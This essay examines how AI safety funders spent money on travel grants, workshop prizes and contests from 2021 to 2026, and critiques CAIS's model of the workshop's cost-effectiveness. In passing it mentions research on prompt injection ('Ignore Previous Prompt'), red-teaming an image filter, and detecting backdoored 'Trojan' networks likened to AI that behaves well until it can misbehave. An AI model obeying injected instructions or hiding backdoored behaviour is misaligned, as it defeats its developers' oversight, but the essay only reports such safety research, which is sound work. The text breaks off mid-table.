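The fund also thought small grants were more promising than general appeals for bringing in new people. It had hoped its open call for applications would attract people from outside its usual circles, but most of the applications it found interesting came from people already working in its areas or belonging to the effective altruism community. It was more hopeful about regrants, and credited much of that to grants below $50,000 for people learning new skills or changing careers. It still thought it was too early to tell, and it had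 shut down by the end of the year.

### Who gets a travel grant

Researchers may get travel money from a workshop, directly from a fund, or as part of a larger grant. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, has an example of the last in *University of California, Berkeley* (2023), though the record's title doesn't mention travel. Open Philanthropy gave the university $26,000 for a small workshop on AI alignment and the theory of voting, and the money also let one of the workshop's organizers, Jobst Heitzig, attend three machine learning conferences.

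Evžen Wybitul gave the fullest account of what a trip costs. His paper, presented at the technical AI governance workshop at ICML 2025, was about how to control access to AI models that people can use for good or harm. In *Retroactive*, he listed $550 for a student ticket, $1,200 for a flight from Prague and $550 for a place to stay. The workshop gave him $1,000. He then raised the remaining $1,300 on Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors decide which to fund.

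Wybitul had already been to Vancouver by then. His laboratory at ETH Zurich could not pay for the trip, but he stretched his finances to go because he was the paper's only author and nobody else would have presented it. The $1,300 therefore did not change who attended. It may have mattered in other ways, since students can risk booking a flight if they expect a refund, and can afford the next conference once they are repaid. The workshop's $1,000 may have influenced his decision if he knew about it before he booked.

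This was his first conference, and he wrote that conversations there had helped him plan the doctorate he was starting. But he described himself as moving from technical AI safety into AI governance, and his research team had received money from two safety funders the previous summer, so he should be counted as a first-time attendee but not as someone new to AI safety. His account of the benefits comes from a request for money, though the details are specific enough to be believable.

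Travel grants from the Long-Term Future Fund also favour people already interested in AI safety. The fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals working in the field. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 327 grants it paid between January 2022 and April 2023, and includes conference travel among the kinds of career support the fund offers. Applicants should show "a strong interest in a priority area", for instance through past experience or familiarity with the field, so a computer vision researcher who was only curious about safety would struggle to qualify.

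The fund's travel awards were small and often for events other than machine learning conferences. Smitha Milli, who had received $370 from Open Philanthropy in 2020, got $1,500 to take part in a symposium on the safety of advanced AI at Oxford. An anonymous recipient got $1,600 to attend a conference and meet people at a center of the effective altruism community, and another recipient got $5,550 for two computer security conferences. One person got $1,500 and another got $3,500 for meetings on the treaty that bans biological weapons.

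Researchers who need a grant to attend a workshop may not hear back in time. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund's median response time was 29 days. The organizers of Trustworthy AI for Good told authors their decisions on June 1, 2026, for a workshop in Seoul on July 10. At the fund's earlier pace, an author who applied that day would have had an even chance of hearing by June 30, ten days before the event. Researchers can apply before they know whether their paper has been accepted, but then the fund has to assess a trip that may not happen. Grants from the workshop itself avoid some of these problems, because the organizers know who has been accepted and can announce grants in the same week.

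That workshop offered two kinds of travel support, one for people from underrepresented groups and one for authors with an accepted paper on cooperative AI. The second was funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems and people can cooperate. The foundation also paid for a prize for the best paper on that theme. A paper on negotiation between AI agents could presumably qualify unchanged, while an author working on a related topic had a reason to add a section on cooperation. The organizers later told applicants who had not heard back to look for funding elsewhere, so there was not enough for everyone.

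Some of the demand for travel money is unrelated to AI safety. Before ICML 2025, the investment firm Pillar VC and three partners offered grants to doctoral students and postdocs at American institutions who had papers to present and had lost their lab's travel funding. The firm wrote that university budgets were being cut everywhere and that many students with accepted papers could no longer afford to go. If so, people who received travel grants in 2025 were more likely to have needed them to attend than recipients a few years earlier.

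Funders publish little about the people who used these grants. The best list comes from the ICLR 2021 workshop, whose organizers named all 25 recipients of free registrations. Fifteen were at American institutions, and two worked for DeepMind and Fujitsu, which could presumably have paid for them. If Open Philanthropy's $3,000 covered everything, the paper awards left $1,500 for registrations, or $60 each. One recipient, Mantas Mazeika, wrote the x-risk sheet with Hendrycks the following year, but free registration for an online conference probably contributed little to that work.

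The Long-Term Future Fund names many of its grantees, but its list also has many anonymous entries, and 52 grantees asked it not to publish a report on their grant. People may have good reasons, such as an employer who doesn't know they are thinking of leaving. As a result, some of the people most relevant to the question, those moving into AI safety from elsewhere, are the hardest to follow up.

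### Prizes, travel and separate events

Funders paid for prizes over the same years as travel and running costs, and the dates don't suggest a move from one to the other. Open Philanthropy was already paying for registrations in 2021, before the large prizes of 2022, and was still paying for prizes in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for both in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund gave people travel grants throughout 2022 and also supplied the prizes for a poster session in London that November. Three entries shared first prize and seven shared second, according to Imperial College London's *Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022* (2022).

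The biggest prizes stopped after 2022. One of their funders had gone bankrupt, which is a simpler explanation than funders changing their minds.

Open Philanthropy's $12,545 for the 2025 governance workshop is the best evidence of a move toward running costs. The grant came from a request for proposals on AI governance and was meant to help machine learning researchers and policy experts talk to each other. Its description doesn't mention prizes. Some of the money may have paid for travel, perhaps including Wybitul's $1,000, though the full sum would cover only about twelve grants of that size. The workshop returned at ICML in 2026. Soder and Wei argued in their proposal, *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, that the subject lacked a consistent venue of its own. ICML prefers first and second editions, so a third may be harder to get.

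Much larger sums went to events that safety organizations ran themselves. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit FAR AI $166,500 for a two-day alignment workshop just before NeurIPS 2023, more than six times its total for all five workshops inside the conferences. It later gave $326,630 for a 2025 conference on the theory of alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epistea* (2025). These grants are not directly comparable with those for conference workshops, which get their rooms free, because a separate event has to pay for its own rooms and often for flights and hotels.

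A separate event doesn't need approval from the conference's selection committee, and its organizers can choose whom to invite, which can help newcomers. In February 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan organized by the AI safety company Conjecture and a Japanese AI company. Conjecture planned to invite about 40 people, half of them alignment researchers from the United States and Britain and half AI researchers, generally senior ones from Japan. Caleb Parikh, who assessed the grant, wanted to encourage people in other areas of AI to work on safety, and he looked at the guest list before approving the grant. He found the Japanese guests harder to judge because he did not know the field there.

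The cost was about $1,800 a person. At that price, $100,000 would have brought about 55 people together for two days. The same sum would have paid for 43 trips like Wybitul's. These figures don't show whether either would have produced more safety research than the 2022 prizes. But a funder who chooses the guests can make sure that half of them are new to the subject, which isn't possible with a prize because the funder has to take whoever enters.

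In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund supported a retreat for the winners of a contest on how to find out what an AI system knows but does not report. Bergal reasoned that the winners had shown unusual promise and that meeting professional researchers tends to get people more involved. She wrote that retreats have a "strong track record" of this but gave no figures.

### What the records leave out

Grant databases do include some small sums. Open Philanthropy published a page for its $370 payment to Milli after having her review it, and the Long-Term Future Fund lists awards of less than $1,000. The gap comes after the first payment, because a workshop can give a student $1,000 of its sponsor's money without anyone recording it. Wybitul's grant is public only because he mentioned it while asking for more funding.

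Some money also passes through more than one funder. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so it partly paid for the fund's travel awards. Good Ventures describes the 2025 governance workshop as held in conjunction with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers. The nonprofit may also have contributed money, so the $12,545 is the minimum the workshop received.

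Adding up the records can mean counting the same prize twice. The Future Fund listed $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge in the summer of 2022, and Open Philanthropy's $1,433,000 grant to CAIS after FTX failed may have covered the same prizes. Money on the Future Fund's list may also never have reached the winners, because the fund published the list months before it collapsed.

Recorded sums can also change. Open Philanthropy revised its figure for the Stanford grant in 2020, and Bergal and colleagues reported both $54,543 and $72,000 for what seems to be the same retreat for contest winners. Websites that copy these records can introduce further errors. Longterm Wiki's *Travel grant to present AI safety paper at ACM FAccT* lists a Manifund grant at about $1,600, but the site's editors have marked the entry as needing attention.

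These gaps matter more for travel and running costs than for prizes. Organizers who want a prize to attract papers have to advertise it, so another $100,000 prize pool would probably have appeared in newsletters and calls for papers. They don't need to advertise a sponsor who pays for lunch or a few students' flights, so funders may well have spent much more on those than their records show.

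## Who entered and who won: newcomers or established safety researchers

Prizes are easier to trace than travel grants because people who win a best-paper award usually mention it on their websites. CAIS does not name the winners in its short description of the 2022 workshop, but authors, employers and colleagues have made five of the awards public.

The workshop gave ten best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, an essay by AE Studio, a software consultancy whose employees wrote one of the winning papers. AE Studio also wrote that the workshop accepted more than a hundred papers. If the organizers accepted between 50 and 90 percent of submissions, the usual range according to McAllister and Gal, they received between 110 and a little over 200, and each had a 5 to 9 percent chance of an award. The $50,000 in prize money averaged less than $500 per accepted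 paper. A researcher who considered those odds might have polished an existing paper for the workshop, but would hardly have started a new project for the money.

AE Studio said its award was in the "adversarial robustness" category, so the judges may have reserved some awards for each of the workshop's areas, though Hendrycks had not mentioned categories in his announcement. If the judges did this, an alignment paper did not have to compete with the far more numerous robustness papers.

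### Five winning papers

The University of Oxford announced the award for *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate. All four belonged to a computer science group that works on control and verification, the use of mathematics to make sure a system behaves as intended. The team already had experience in safety research. Skalse had co-written a 2019 paper on how training could produce a system with goals its developers never intended, a central worry in the field, and he and Abate had a second paper at the same workshop. Griffin and Abate published further safety research in 2024, on how developers might use AI systems they do not trust.

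*Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), by Perez and Ribeiro of AE Studio, won an award. It describes how users can make a language model disregard its developer's instructions. AE Studio built software for clients and did research on data science and brain-computer interfaces, so of the five teams, theirs best fits the description of newcomers to AI safety.

In its essay, published some months after ChatGPT came out, AE Studio wrote that its mission now included paying close attention to existential risk from AI, and perhaps contributing to neglected ways of reducing it. The firm did not credit the award with this change, but it used the award to advertise, ending the essay with an appeal for clients. A joking footnote offers a free doughnut to anyone who spends at least $100,000 with the firm. That is twenty times an equal share of the best-paper money, so the prestige was probably worth more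 to AE Studio than the cash. The essay does not cover the later careers of Perez and Ribeiro.

Rando lists a best-paper award on his homepage for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, which he wrote with Daniel Paleka, David Lindner, Lennart Heim and Florian Tramèr. Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zurich, had already published for years on attacks against machine learning models, and Lindner had worked on teaching AI agents what people want. Rando has stayed in the field, co-authoring a 2023 paper on the limits of training AI systems with human feedback and a 2024 conference paper on truthfulness in language models.

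Stable Diffusion, the image generator this paper examines, became publicly available in August 2022, a month after Hendrycks announced the prizes and about five weeks before the deadline. The authors must therefore have done the work while the prize was on offer, so the prize could have influenced their choice of project. But a popular new system with an undocumented safety filter would have interested security researchers anyway, and the paper would have suited several other workshops that year.

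*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program able to play Go at the level of top professionals could lose to an opponent that human amateurs beat easily. Its ten authors included researchers from MIT, Berkeley and FAR AI, an alignment research nonprofit. Adam Gleave founded FAR AI after working at Google DeepMind and taking a doctorate at Berkeley, according to his biography on the web page for a later version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Stuart Russell, a co-author, was already one of the best-known academics to warn about advanced AI. If the prizes were meant for newcomers, this team was far from the intended group.

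The paper won both a best-paper award and an award for its x-risk analysis, according to *Go Attack* (2022), a post by the designer of the team's poster. One paper could therefore take money from both halves of the fund, which Hendrycks had left unclear. No other winner of an analysis award is known, so it is unclear how many were insiders. Still, the founder of an alignment nonprofit is the sort of person who could write a good analysis with little effort. The post is dated December 1, eight days before the workshop, so the organizers had apparently picked winners by then and gone ahead with the prizes after FTX failed.

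The Go paper later appeared at ICML, a much more selective venue than any workshop. FAR AI kept working on the problem and tested three ways of defending Go programs in *Beyond the Board*. The defenses stopped known attacks, but new attacks got through.

Stephen Casper's award is harder to match to a paper. His profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and his own website both list a best-paper award from the workshop, but neither names the paper. The most likely candidate is *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, by Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, which NeurIPS lists among the workshop's papers. It presents a method for finding human-understandable flaws in image classifiers. Casper had already worked on this in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries* (2021), which dates from nine months before the prizes were offered and also includes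 copy/paste attacks. He has since finished a doctorate at MIT, spent time at the UK AI Security Institute, written for the International AI Safety Report and become an assistant professor at Harvard.

### Counting the newcomers

One reasonable rule is to call a team new if, before July 2022, none of its authors had published on AI safety or worked for an organization devoted to it. The definition of AI safety has to include robustness and monitoring, because the workshop covered both.

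By this rule, only one of the five known winning teams was new, the one from AE Studio. That classification is based on the firm's line of business, not on a full list of Perez and Ribeiro's publications. If the judges gave every paper the same amount, the new team got $5,000 of the $25,000 that these five papers won. The other five winners are unknown, so new teams could have won from one to six of the ten awards, or $5,000 to $30,000. Six is unlikely, because AE Studio mentioned DeepMind among the winners' institutions and none of the five known teams has an obvious connection to it. At least one of the unknown papers therefore probably came from a company that already employed safety researchers.

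A rule about teams can hide individual newcomers. The five papers have 24 authors, and some of the younger ones may have been publishing on safety for the first time. But a student who writes a first safety paper with Tramèr or Russell has usually entered the field through that supervisor, often months before anyone considers a workshop. The prize money is also small when a large team shares it. An equal share of the best-paper fund would have given each Go paper author $500.

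Judging by the known winners probably overstates how well the prize kept people in safety research. Casper and Rando have good reason to list a safety award because it helps them in their current field. A winner who went back to speeding up image classifiers has less reason to list it and is harder to find.

Winners are also a poor sample of entrants. Experience helps people write good papers, so newcomers may have written a fair share of the ninety or more accepted papers that won nothing, and a prize can attract people who don't win it. NeurIPS has web pages for the workshop's papers, so someone could spend a few days looking up what each author had published before 2022. That would be much better evidence on newcomers than the careers of ten winning teams, though it still wouldn't show why they entered.

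### Why later careers prove little

At least one author from each of the four experienced teams was still working on safety in 2024 or later. CAIS could fairly say that its judges picked people who stayed in the field, but not that the prize was the reason they stayed.

Casper is the clearest case, because his 2021 paper shows that he was already doing the same kind of research before there was a prize to win. The other winners are similar, though less obviously. Judges look for good research, and someone who has just written one of the ten best safety papers out of a hundred is likely to write more of them anyway. The winners would probably have had much the same careers without the money.

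OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before the workshop, and over the next two years language model safety went from a small specialty to a subject with jobs, funding and commercial customers. Perez and Ribeiro had written about a weakness that soon worried companies building on these models. Authors who lost in 2022 saw the same opportunities as those who won, and many presumably took them.

Prizes could also help people by bringing them together. Casper and Rando, both winners, worked together on two papers the following year, one of which has more than thirty authors, including Lindner. The workshop might have introduced them, but it took place online, and people who work on neighboring problems have many other ways to meet.

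An award may also help a doctoral student who has already chosen a safety career get an interview or a grant. This effect was probably small for Casper. MATS lists the award alongside a Hoopes Prize and three later honors, and his publications would have mattered more to Harvard than any of them.

CAIS could have learned something by comparing the winners with the papers that narrowly missed winning, since the judges presumably had scores or a shortlist. But with only ten winners, if seven winning teams and five of the runners-up were still working in safety three years later, the difference could easily be due to chance.

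### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The $50,000 challenge at NeurIPS 2022 ran until November 4, and the organizers released their data only in mid-July, so nobody could have had an entry ready before then. *Trojan Detection Challenge*, the competition's website, describes three tracks. Entrants could try to tell networks containing a Trojan from clean ones, work out what a Trojan did and what triggered it, or build Trojans that were hard to detect. In a final round, everyone tried to detect the Trojans that the winner of the third track had designed.

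Some of the rules made it easier for outsiders to take part. The organizers barred teams from training extra networks because they thought it would favor those with more computing power. Student teams who could not otherwise afford to enter could apply for $100 in computing credits. First-place teams also received free conference registration, a short talk there and co-authorship of a paper on the results. An unknown student might value these more than the cash.

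The organizers explained why the task mattered for advanced AI, comparing a hidden Trojan to a future system that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave. Entrants didn't have to agree with this argument or write about it. A security specialist could treat the challenge as a puzzle, win, and return to other work in November. That person would have done some new research on Trojans but wouldn't have joined the safety field for long.

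The organizers published final leaderboards on November 27, but their account of the challenge does not include the number of teams, the winners' backgrounds or the amounts paid. They thanked Open Philanthropy, not the FTX Future Fund, as their sponsor, which makes it more likely that Open Philanthropy's February 2023 grant to CAIS covered these prizes rather than the workshop's.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

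Language models generally improve at a task as they get larger. Entrants in this contest, which ran from June 27 to October 27, 2022, looked for tasks at which larger models do worse. The organizers hoped these tasks would reveal cases where training teaches a model something people do not want. They offered up to $250,000 in prizes: one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 each, and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each.

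*Inverse Scaling Prize* reports that the first round drew 43 submissions, four of which won third prizes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the results, reports 99 submissions over both rounds. Slightly more than 80 were distinct, so some entrants had apparently revised a task and resubmitted it. The organizers tested the tasks on several families of models, including some they had held back, and used paid workers to check that people could do them. They awarded prizes to 11 submissions in all.

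The organizers awarded eleven third prizes, one more than they had planned. They withheld the grand prize and all five second prizes because they had not found the major, long-lasting problems they were looking for. Each third prize was worth $5,000, for a total of $55,000, or 22 percent of the advertised maximum.

This arrangement is good for a funder, since a contest can attract attention by offering $250,000 and cost less than a quarter of that. Entrants may like it less. Nobody won the grand prize, so anyone who had planned around it might be more skeptical of the next large sum. Announced sums can also be misleading when comparing contests. The Inverse Scaling Prize advertised five times as much prize money as the workshop's best-paper fund, but it probably paid out almost the same amount.

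Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI $49,500 to support the contest. This is $5,500 short of eleven full prizes, and the rest may have come from another source. The organizers did not announce that Open Philanthropy had funded the prize pool until March 2023, nearly five months after entries closed. FAR AI received money to support one safety prize within months of its founder winning another. This shows how small the group of people involved was, but it was not improper, since different people ran the two contests.

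Winners could co-author the paper on the results or have their prize paid to a nonprofit. The second option would appeal to people who cared more about the cause than the money, and it cost the organizers nothing. The contest was probably more open to beginners than the workshop, since many of the winning tasks were easy for people to do, and inventing such a task takes less training than writing a research paper. Neither the entry numbers nor the prize totals show how many beginners took part.

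### SafeBench

CAIS later ran SafeBench, a larger contest for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, paid for the $250,000 in prizes, and the contest closed in February 2025. The ML Safety Newsletter had promised news of a $500,000 benchmarking competition in 2022, and SafeBench may be a smaller version of that plan.

Nearly a hundred submissions arrived, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be and how easy it was to measure. This time the organizers awarded everything they had offered. Three submissions won $50,000 each, as much as the whole best-paper fund of 2022, and five won $20,000 each.

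The Center for AI Safety wrote that it had run the contest to "stimulate and reward" research, and at least one first prize looks more like a reward. It went to AgentDojo, a way of testing AI agents under attack. Researchers at Invariant Labs, a company, and ETH Zurich released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that December, before entries closed. The prospect of $50,000 may have encouraged them, but they had an ordinary academic reason to build it. Tramèr was one of them, so he shared in both a 2022 workshop award and a 2025 first prize.

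Cybench, another first-prize winner, tests how well AI agents handle computer security tasks. Its team was less typical because Zhang, a Stanford law student, created it with computer science students, under the guidance of the law professor Daniel Ho and the computer scientists Percy Liang and Dan Boneh, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Zhang was already a fellow at a Stanford laboratory that applies data science to law and policy. Although he is the sort of entrant a funder might hope to attract, the laboratory and its professors explain his involvement at least as well as the prize does.

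| Award or contest | Entries | Prizes given | Sum offered | Sum paid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Workshop best papers, 2022 | More than 100 accepted papers | 10 | $50,000 | Probably all of it | AE Studio; ML Safety Newsletter |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | $50,000 | Unknown | *Trojan Detection Challenge* |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 | Up to $250,000 | About $55,000 | *Inverse Scaling* |
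| SafeBench, 2024–25 | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Center for AI Safety |

The contests with known numbers each drew about a hundred entries, although their prize funds differed by a factor of five. The contests differed in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the effect of money. A benchmark takes months to build and an inverse scaling task perhaps days, so SafeBench may have needed its large prizes to attract as many people. But there is no sign that a bigger prize fund alone attracts many newcomers.

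### What the Future Fund learned from an open call

The best evidence on whether money attracts outsiders comes from grants, not prizes. On February 28, 2022, the FTX Future Fund opened a three-week call for funding applications from anyone and publicized it heavily on Twitter. It kept the form short and published many examples of projects it wanted to see. It received more than 1,700 applications.

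The fund's staff had hoped to attract people from neighboring circles, such as technology founders who had read about existential risk but never worked on it. They "didn't really get much of that". Most of the promising applications came from people already in the fund's areas or in effective altruism, so the staff judged that this part of the experiment went worse than expected. They funded 69 applications, about 4 percent, for some $26 million, and 15 of those grants were for AI.

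On first reading, reviewers rated 43 percent of applications as having some chance of funding and 20 percent as worth fairly close consideration. The fund paid for 18 percent of the latter group, so although the call reached many people, the fund turned nearly all of them away.

Outsiders may have sent weaker proposals because they knew less about the problems. Alternatively, the reviewers may have preferred proposals written in familiar terms, in which case the call attracted more useful newcomers than the reviewers noticed. The fund did not publish the applicants' backgrounds, so the numbers fit either explanation. Judges at a safety workshop could also prefer familiar terms, particularly when they read x-risk analyses.

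The comparison with workshop prizes is limited because the fund was looking mostly for people to start projects, in fields from biosecurity to space governance. Founding an organization is a far bigger step than submitting a paper to a different workshop, so a prize might attract new researchers even though an open call failed to attract new founders. Still, if the fund mostly found people its community already knew, even with $26 million in grants and a wide publicity campaign, $100,000 in prizes probably did not do much better.

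The fund also set aside up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for beginners in machine learning and technical safety, with room for up to 100 students. At full enrollment, that was $4,900 per student, about the same as an equal share of the workshop's best-paper money. Some of those students would have entered the field anyway, and others probably left it after the summer. But the money paid for study that had not yet happened, unlike a prize for a finished paper.

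## The Center for AI Safety's own estimate of what the workshop was worth

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used a mathematical model to estimate how much research its 2022 workshop added beyond what people would have done anyway. Its paper, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), came out seven months after the workshop and covers three NeurIPS events: the ML Safety Workshop, the Trojan Detection Challenge and a social event for people interested in ML safety.

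CAIS's analysts estimated that the workshop would add the equivalent of 360 years of research for $110,000, making it about 19 times as cost-effective as paying an outstanding scientist directly. They called their work a starting point for discussion and described most of their assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". CAIS was also judging its own program, and Hendrycks, who had announced the prizes, gave the analysts high-level guidance. Nobody else seems to have quantified what the prizes achieved.

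### The quality-adjusted research year

The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community, at peak productivity. The scientist studies adversarial robustness, or something equally relevant to safety, does all the work now and stays in the AI profession. The analysts adjust the figure for anyone who differs from this description. If they consider a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, they count each hour spent on it as ten hours.

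They multiply these adjustments together and add up the result over a 60-year career:

QARYs per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

S is the value of an hour of this person's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's, and A is ability. Both stay constant, while the other five factors can change from year to year. L is the amount of research the person does, R is the relevance of the topic, P is productivity compared with the person's peak, D is the discount for future work, and K is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit is the difference between the total with the program and the total without it. The analysts divide the benefit by the cost in millions of dollars to get cost-effectiveness.

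Their simplest example, which ignores discounting, is an imaginary program that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers of average ability, all working at full productivity for 60 years. Without the program, they would all work on topics irrelevant to safety and produce no QARYs. The program gives each of them a 1 percent chance of working on adversarial robustness instead, which is worth 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs. It therefore produces 60 QARYs in total, or 600 per $1 million.

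Even with only a 1 percent chance, the program looks productive because the change lasts for 60 years. Similarly, CAIS expected each of the real events in the model to change people's research only slightly, but for a long time.

### Costs, participants and weights

The workshop's budget included $100,000 for awards and only about $500 for the event itself. Most of the rest was for organizing and judging.

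The analysts counted contenders, who submitted papers, and attendees, who came without submitting anything. The organizers had no precise attendance figures, so the analysts roughly estimated how many people watched at least one complete presentation. For the social, they counted people who stayed longer than five minutes.

A larger prize fund raises the amount each contender can expect to win, which attracts more contenders, but the extra competition lowers that amount again. The analysts solved for the point where these two effects balance. Their first set of results implies about 570 participants in the workshop, 300 at the social, and 200 in the Trojan challenge.

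The Center then weighted research hours by seniority. A professor's hour counts as ten of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist's, so a professor's hour is worth 100 of a student's. After graduating, students count as about 0.67 of a scientist on average, because a few of them will become professors. A 5 percent chance of becoming a professor would contribute 0.5 by itself.

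The Center for AI Safety published the benefit at each stage of the calculation:

| Stage | Workshop | Trojan challenge | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $110,000 | $65,000 | $5,200 |
| QARYs if every participant gains 0.6, as in the simple example | 340 | 120 | 180 |
| After weighting by seniority | 710 | 45 | 400 |
| After adding ability and the relevance of topics | 5,200 | 360 | 2,100 |
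| After adding productivity, departures from AI and the discount | 360 | 26 | 150 |
| Final QARYs per $1 million | 3,300 | 390 | 29,000 |

Adjusting for seniority roughly doubled the estimates for the workshop and the social, which professors attended. It cut the estimate for the Trojan challenge by more than half because many entrants were engineers. Adjusting for ability made no difference because the analysts assumed everyone was average.

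The last stage reduced all three estimates about fourteenfold, almost entirely because of the discount. CAIS discounts research by 20 percent for each year it lies in the future, so research two years from now is worth 36 percent less than research today. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about as much as four and a half years of work done today.

The analysts chose a high discount because new research subjects often grow exponentially, and someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. They thought even 30 percent was plausible, which would lower the workshop's total to roughly 225 QARYs. They also acknowledged the opposing view that the most valuable safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts, which would justify a lower discount and raise the total. The ranking of the three events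 would stay the same with either discount, since all of them aim to influence research that starts immediately.

### What CAIS expected entrants to do differently

An entrant could have done more relevant research to win a prize, or changed direction afterwards. CAIS had different expectations for the workshop and the challenge.

Everyone who entered the Trojan challenge had to work on Trojans during the contest. The analysts rated that topic at 10, or ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. They guessed that half of the scientists, professors and students who entered were already doing relevant Trojan research and the other half were working on topics rated at 0.1. Average relevance before the contest was therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

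The analysts assumed that the contest then moved 2 percent of these entrants' research to Trojans, which makes the new average 0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10, or about 5.15. That 2 percent is drawn from all of the entrants' research, and half of that 2 percent was already about Trojans, so only about 1 percent of their work changes subject. The analysts assumed that engineers would not change what they worked on after the contest.

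The Center for AI Safety, which ran the workshop's prizes, did not expect contenders to do significantly more relevant research while preparing their entries than they would have done otherwise. It expected the benefit to come from a small shift in their research afterwards, partly because of the x-risk appendices.

When a reader asked where the size of that shift came from, one of the analysts explained the calculation. CAIS had asked people with direct experience of running such events, and for workshops it seems to have relied mainly on one of them. They started from about 107 submitted papers, a figure adjusted for authors who appeared on more than one, so the true number of submissions was probably higher. They thought the workshop would be responsible for the following papers:

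| Relevance of the paper (adversarial robustness = 1) | Expected number of papers | Chance that a paper would not have existed otherwise | Contribution to total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 0.15 |

The last column is the product of the other three. Multiplying only the second and third gives the organizers' own estimate of how many papers existed because of the workshop, which is about two out of 107. If those two existed only because of the prizes, each cost nearly $50,000.

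The contributions add up to 9.45, or about 0.09 per paper. More than half comes from the top row, a one-in-twenty chance that the workshop led to a single paper on a topic rated at 100. Nobody can check that guess against what happened, because the most likely outcome is no such paper. If the organizers had put the chance at one in fifty, the total would have been about a third lower.

The analyst's explanation also appears to contain a mistake. The analyst estimated that without the workshop, 3 percent of the papers would have been on topics rated at 100, 30 percent on topics rated at 10, 30 percent on adversarial robustness or something equally relevant, and most of the rest on topics rated at 0.1. Those shares give an average of about 6.3, but the analyst reported 3.41. The mistake should matter little for the final result, which depends on the change in relevance, not the starting point.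 Either way, the organizers believed that about a third of the papers would have been on topics at least as relevant as Trojans even without the workshop.

### Four people, or one professor

The published stages imply that CAIS assumed an average shift of about 0.07 points of relevance per participant, including people who only watched a talk. That is equivalent to four of the 570 participants leaving completely irrelevant subjects to study Trojans for the rest of their careers, or to all 570 making that switch for 0.7 percent of their research. CAIS points out that its model cannot distinguish between these cases. The difference would matter a great deal to a funder who wants new people in the field.

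Four people out of 570 is not an absurd number, but the value of each switch depends heavily on the person's seniority. A professor who made the same switch would be worth just over 400 QARYs (10 × 10 × about 4.2 years after discounting), which is more than the whole workshop. A PhD student would be worth less than 30. By CAIS's measure, a prize is therefore much more valuable if it persuades an established academic to switch than if it persuades a beginner, although beginners are probably easier to persuade.

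The model also has no separate category for newcomers, so an event could score well without adding anyone to the field. Someone who moves from an irrelevant subject to adversarial robustness gains one point, while a safety researcher who moves from Trojans to a topic rated at 100 gains 90.

Perhaps the weakest part of the estimate is its assumption that the shift lasts. Safety jobs grew after ChatGPT, so someone who changed subject in 2023 because of the workshop might have done so in 2024 anyway. The workshop should then be credited with only one year of the change. About 20 percent of the discounted benefit falls in the first year, so the workshop's total would be roughly 70 QARYs, or 650 per $1 million. If the person would otherwise have switched in 2025, the total would be about 130 QARYs.

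Even 650 QARYs per $1 million is well above what CAIS estimated for funding researchers directly. It calculated that $500,000 would pay a research scientist to work on Trojans for a year and produce 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. It assumed this scientist had ten times the average ability and would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant. Funding an equally able PhD student for five years would cost $250,000 and produce 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per $1 million.

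The workshop does better mainly because it cost about $200 per participant. Getting its 360 QARYs by hiring outstanding scientists would cost more than $2 million. But the workshop estimate is less certain, because it depends on a change in people's later careers that nobody has observed. A funder who pays a scientist's salary for a year can be fairly sure of getting a year of research.

CAIS used the same method for its student programs and estimated that ML Safety Scholars, the summer course for beginners, produced 6.4 QARYs for $330,000, or 19 per $1 million. By these estimates, a dollar spent on the online workshop did as much good as $170 spent on the course. Students start their research careers later, and the method heavily discounts later work. The analysts also thought the course had changed participants' future topics only a little. It is still hard to believe that a day of talks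 and posters was so much better value than a summer of study, which is a good reason to distrust the size of the estimates for professionals.

### The last $75,000

The analysts also estimated what would happen if CAIS ran the same workshop with $75,000 less in awards. It would cost $35,000 and produce 250 QARYs, or about 7,000 per $1 million. They presented this as a sign that a simple change could make workshops much more cost-effective, but did not calculate what the extra prize money achieved. That takes only a subtraction:

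| | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
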